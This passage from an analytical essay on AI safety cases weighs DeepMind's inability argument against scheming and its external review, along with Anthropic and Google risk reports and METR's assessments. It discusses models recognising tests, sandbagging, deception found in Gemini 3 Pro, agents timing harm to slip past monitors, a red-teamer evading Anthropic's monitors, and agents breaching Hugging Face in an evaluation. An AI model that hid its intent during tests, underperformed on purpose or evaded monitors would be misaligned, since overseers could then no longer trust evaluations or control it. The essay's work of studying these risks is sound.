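It was also unclear which system the claim was about. The reviewers modelled a realistic deployment with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and complained that DeepMind had tested only the language model at its centre. That is a little unfair, since DeepMind ran the model with software that prompted it to plan and reflect. But memory that builds up over many sessions could give an agent awareness of its setting that a single-session test would miss.

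The most damaging objection is to the first branch, because people who were under ordinary oversight and weren't hiding anything have still caused large losses. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

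Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents still undermine the premise, although DeepMind could reply that they were accidents and its case is about scheming. If an honest mistake can get through a company's checks and cause a disaster, so can a deliberate change that looks like one. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorised positions that cost the French bank nearly €5 billion in 2008. This is closer to scheming because the trader deceived his employer on purpose.

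Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests check the same thing, whether the agent realises that it has to change a configuration file. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others counted weakly against it. They concluded that the results are moderate evidence that the model is poor at these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

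The reviewers label ten of their 20 objections as ones that DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind thought the case would hold for the near future anyway. Barrett and colleagues respond that a developer who leaves a known weakness in place should estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable, which DeepMind did not do.

The reviewers also noticed that the case would hold only for immediate successors released within about four months. DeepMind published the case in May 2025, so it had expired by the time the review came out in April 2026.

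### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A behavioural argument assumes that the tests represent the situations the system will meet in use. Test awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can break this assumption even if every test task is realistic, because the model's belief that it is being tested is part of the test situation and is usually absent in use.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests tell us anything about its behaviour in use, so after n clean tests the upper limit on its failure rate is no longer 3/n but

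3 / ((1 − a) × n)

After 3,000 tests without a failure, developers would normally claim a failure rate below 0.1%. If the model recognised 90% of them as tests, only 300 count, and the limit rises to 1%. If it recognised all of them, the results support no limit. Developers can't simply discard the tests it recognised, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

When a developer repeats a test on a new model, the model might attack a software project less often than the old one did but remark more often that it is being tested. The developer can't tell from the attack rate alone whether the new model is better behaved or better at spotting tests.

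Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. According to a reader's summary in the comments on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, awareness made Gemini models behave more safely in some cases and less safely in others, for example when a model concluded that it was supposed to demonstrate its skill at deception. The same summary reports that removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the scenarios reduced sabotage. A test whose wording invites bad behaviour can therefore make a model look less safe than it is.

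An inability argument is vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. DeepMind's reviewers point out that a model needs some situational awareness to recognise a test of situational awareness and fail it on purpose, so the tests work best on models that lack the ability anyway. Training a model to pass, as Clymer and colleagues require, partly addresses this, because it is harder to keep failing a task while being trained to succeed at it. The reviewers found that DeepMind had used no measures against sandbagging.

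### The criticism from York

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI developers start the safety argument too late. In their view, a developer calls a model safe to release because it has looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engine makers also run tests, for example against bird strikes, but only as one step in a long series of careful design decisions.

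The York researchers propose that developers begin before training. A company worried that its model could help somebody make a biological weapon might first try to keep the relevant material out of the training data. Because it can't remove everything, it would also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it would add further safeguards because that training is imperfect too. After each step, it would record the remaining danger, and a named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept it. Managers would also consider the dangers of a new design, such as one that performs better but reasons in a way people can't read, before anyone built it.

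Developers could answer that they already do some of this. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Rewarding safe-looking reasoning might teach a model to write it without following it. Google reports that it did not reward Gemini 3 Pro for the content of its reasoning, apart from length penalties and minor exceptions. It then checked the transcripts and found 99.98% of them comprehensible. This is a small process argument of the kind York wants, because Google chose during training to protect something the model's safety depends on.

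Feakins and colleagues' better answer is that careful decisions help only if developers know what the decisions lead to. An engine designer can calculate what a thicker blade will do, but an AI developer who removes texts about viruses from the training data has to test the finished model to find out what information about viruses it can still give. In their example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used extra training to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and the results can be distorted if a model detects that it is being tested.

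York's criticism is stronger on points that don't require predicting the effects of training. A company can show that it tested the same version it released, that the model had no access to the software that scored it, and that somebody has the authority to stop a release. DeepMind's reviewers independently asked for much the same evidence.

### Guards against a system that might work around them

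If developers can't show that a model is unable to cause harm, they need safeguards that would stop it. The safeguards in cars and reactors deal with accidental failures, such as when an emergency brake stops a car whose pedestrian detector has missed someone. An AI agent with goals of its own might wait to cause harm until its safeguards wouldn't work.

Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, and tests show that a monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If the misses are unrelated to the agent's choices, one task in 100,000 ends in harm that nobody stops. If the agent attempts only the actions that the monitor will miss, the figure is one in 1,000, the same as with no monitor.

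Littlewood and Rushby's calculation for a guard that may have no faults would still hold, because it assumes that a faulty guard fails whenever the main system does. But it requires a guard that is simple enough to be fault-free and that the agent cannot alter. A fixed limit on which files an agent may open could qualify. A monitor that judges whether an agent's work looks suspicious is usually another language model, and nobody could credibly claim that it never makes a mistake.

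METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tested such monitors at Anthropic. According to METR's progress report for June 2026, one of its researchers spent weeks there playing a misbehaving agent and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors in the same way, because they do much of their planning in writing.

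That reassurance depends on models continuing to plan in writing. Google warns that readable reasoning may be fragile, and that its safety benefits could be lost if a model starts to reason less legibly. Google found nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning comprehensible, but readable reasoning can still leave things out.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers who rely on containment can no longer treat an agent trying to get around its limits as hypothetical, even during a test.

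### Developers' risk reports

Google's later documents show how much it relies on inability arguments. Google repeated most of the tests from the 2025 case on Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. In many cases it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is odd because it did much better on cybersecurity. The lower scores might be due to noise, poorly chosen prompts or, less probably, sandbagging.

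Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive people in certain limited circumstances. Google accepted that this could affect users but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. The evidence about trustworthiness was unfavourable, so the conclusion depended almost entirely on the inability argument. Google described its approach to misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. It considered its tests of whether the model could automate AI research a more mature approach.

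Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published six days before the external review, goes further by including a level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches this level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, taking into account the model's tendencies and abilities and the company's defences. Google can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it considers the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The second option is a trustworthiness argument, which is hard to support when models can tell they are being tested.

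Google does not require a safety case at this level. In 2025, it defined a "critical" level in almost the same way, but the new framework makes this a "tracked" level, meant for significant but not severe harm. Only critical levels now require a safety case, and for misalignment those depend on how far a model can speed up or automate AI research. The change is an improvement in one way, because the old level had no criteria for accepting risk. But Google will be able to use a model that is too capable for the 2025 inability argument without writing a safety case to replace that argument.

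Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue for a particular level of risk. The first, in 2025, covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions the models might take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to material the public can't see. For Claude Opus 4.6, it read an unredacted version of the sabotage report from February 2026 and then a revised version in March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

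METR reviewed another Anthropic report less favourably. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A reviewer of a safety case is supposed to check whether the argument establishes that the risk is low, so METR could reach this verdict without showing that the risk was high.

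The latest of these reports, from August 2026, covers events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on it, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review but had not done so. He thinks it should request one next time. He also thinks the month between the report's cutoff and its publication now seems long, given how fast the models change.

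METR has also started to write its own assessments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, in which METR examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR states that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Outsiders rarely give readers that assurance about a company's own report.

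### Evaluators inside the companies

DeepMind's reviewers had to guess which teams would use the model and who would oversee it, though someone working inside the company could find out. METR based its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on material Anthropic shared, but the METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors had access to internal systems and could try the monitors directly.

Evaluators with that kind of access can check the facts that York and DeepMind's reviewers wanted, such as whether the safeguards in the report were switched on and whether anyone reads the monitor's alerts. They can also keep pace with releases, which a team reading published papers for one day a week cannot. But they can't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, and they are there by agreement with the company, whereas a nuclear regulator can prohibit the activity it oversees.

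### Whether safety cases are worth writing

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are useful for these systems. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that writing them harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint resembles the old one about "paper safety".

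DeepMind's case gives some support to both sides. DeepMind listed ten serious weaknesses and still kept its conclusion, which is what Greenblatt would expect from people who start with a conclusion to defend. But because DeepMind set out its argument step by step, the reviewers could see that all of it depended on the comparison with human employees, which a table of test scores would not have shown.

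Clymer and colleagues suggest that a third party should write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The objection seems weak here, because the external review of DeepMind's case was effectively a risk case and found problems that the developer had missed. The review would have been more useful before the release than eleven months after publication.

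Readers of a safety case also need to know how much risk would remain if they accepted it. DeepMind gave no estimate, and "very low but not negligible" could mean one chance in 100 or one in a million. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that a developer's systems cause a catastrophe during one period of use. That limit isn't especially strict. If companies released ten systems a year that each just met it, and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 1% a year.

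Any figure a developer published would rest mostly on judgement, and Graydon and Holloway's warnings about false precision would apply to it. But even a rough range would help, because METR and other reviewers could then say whether they disagreed with Anthropic by a factor of two or a factor of a thousand.
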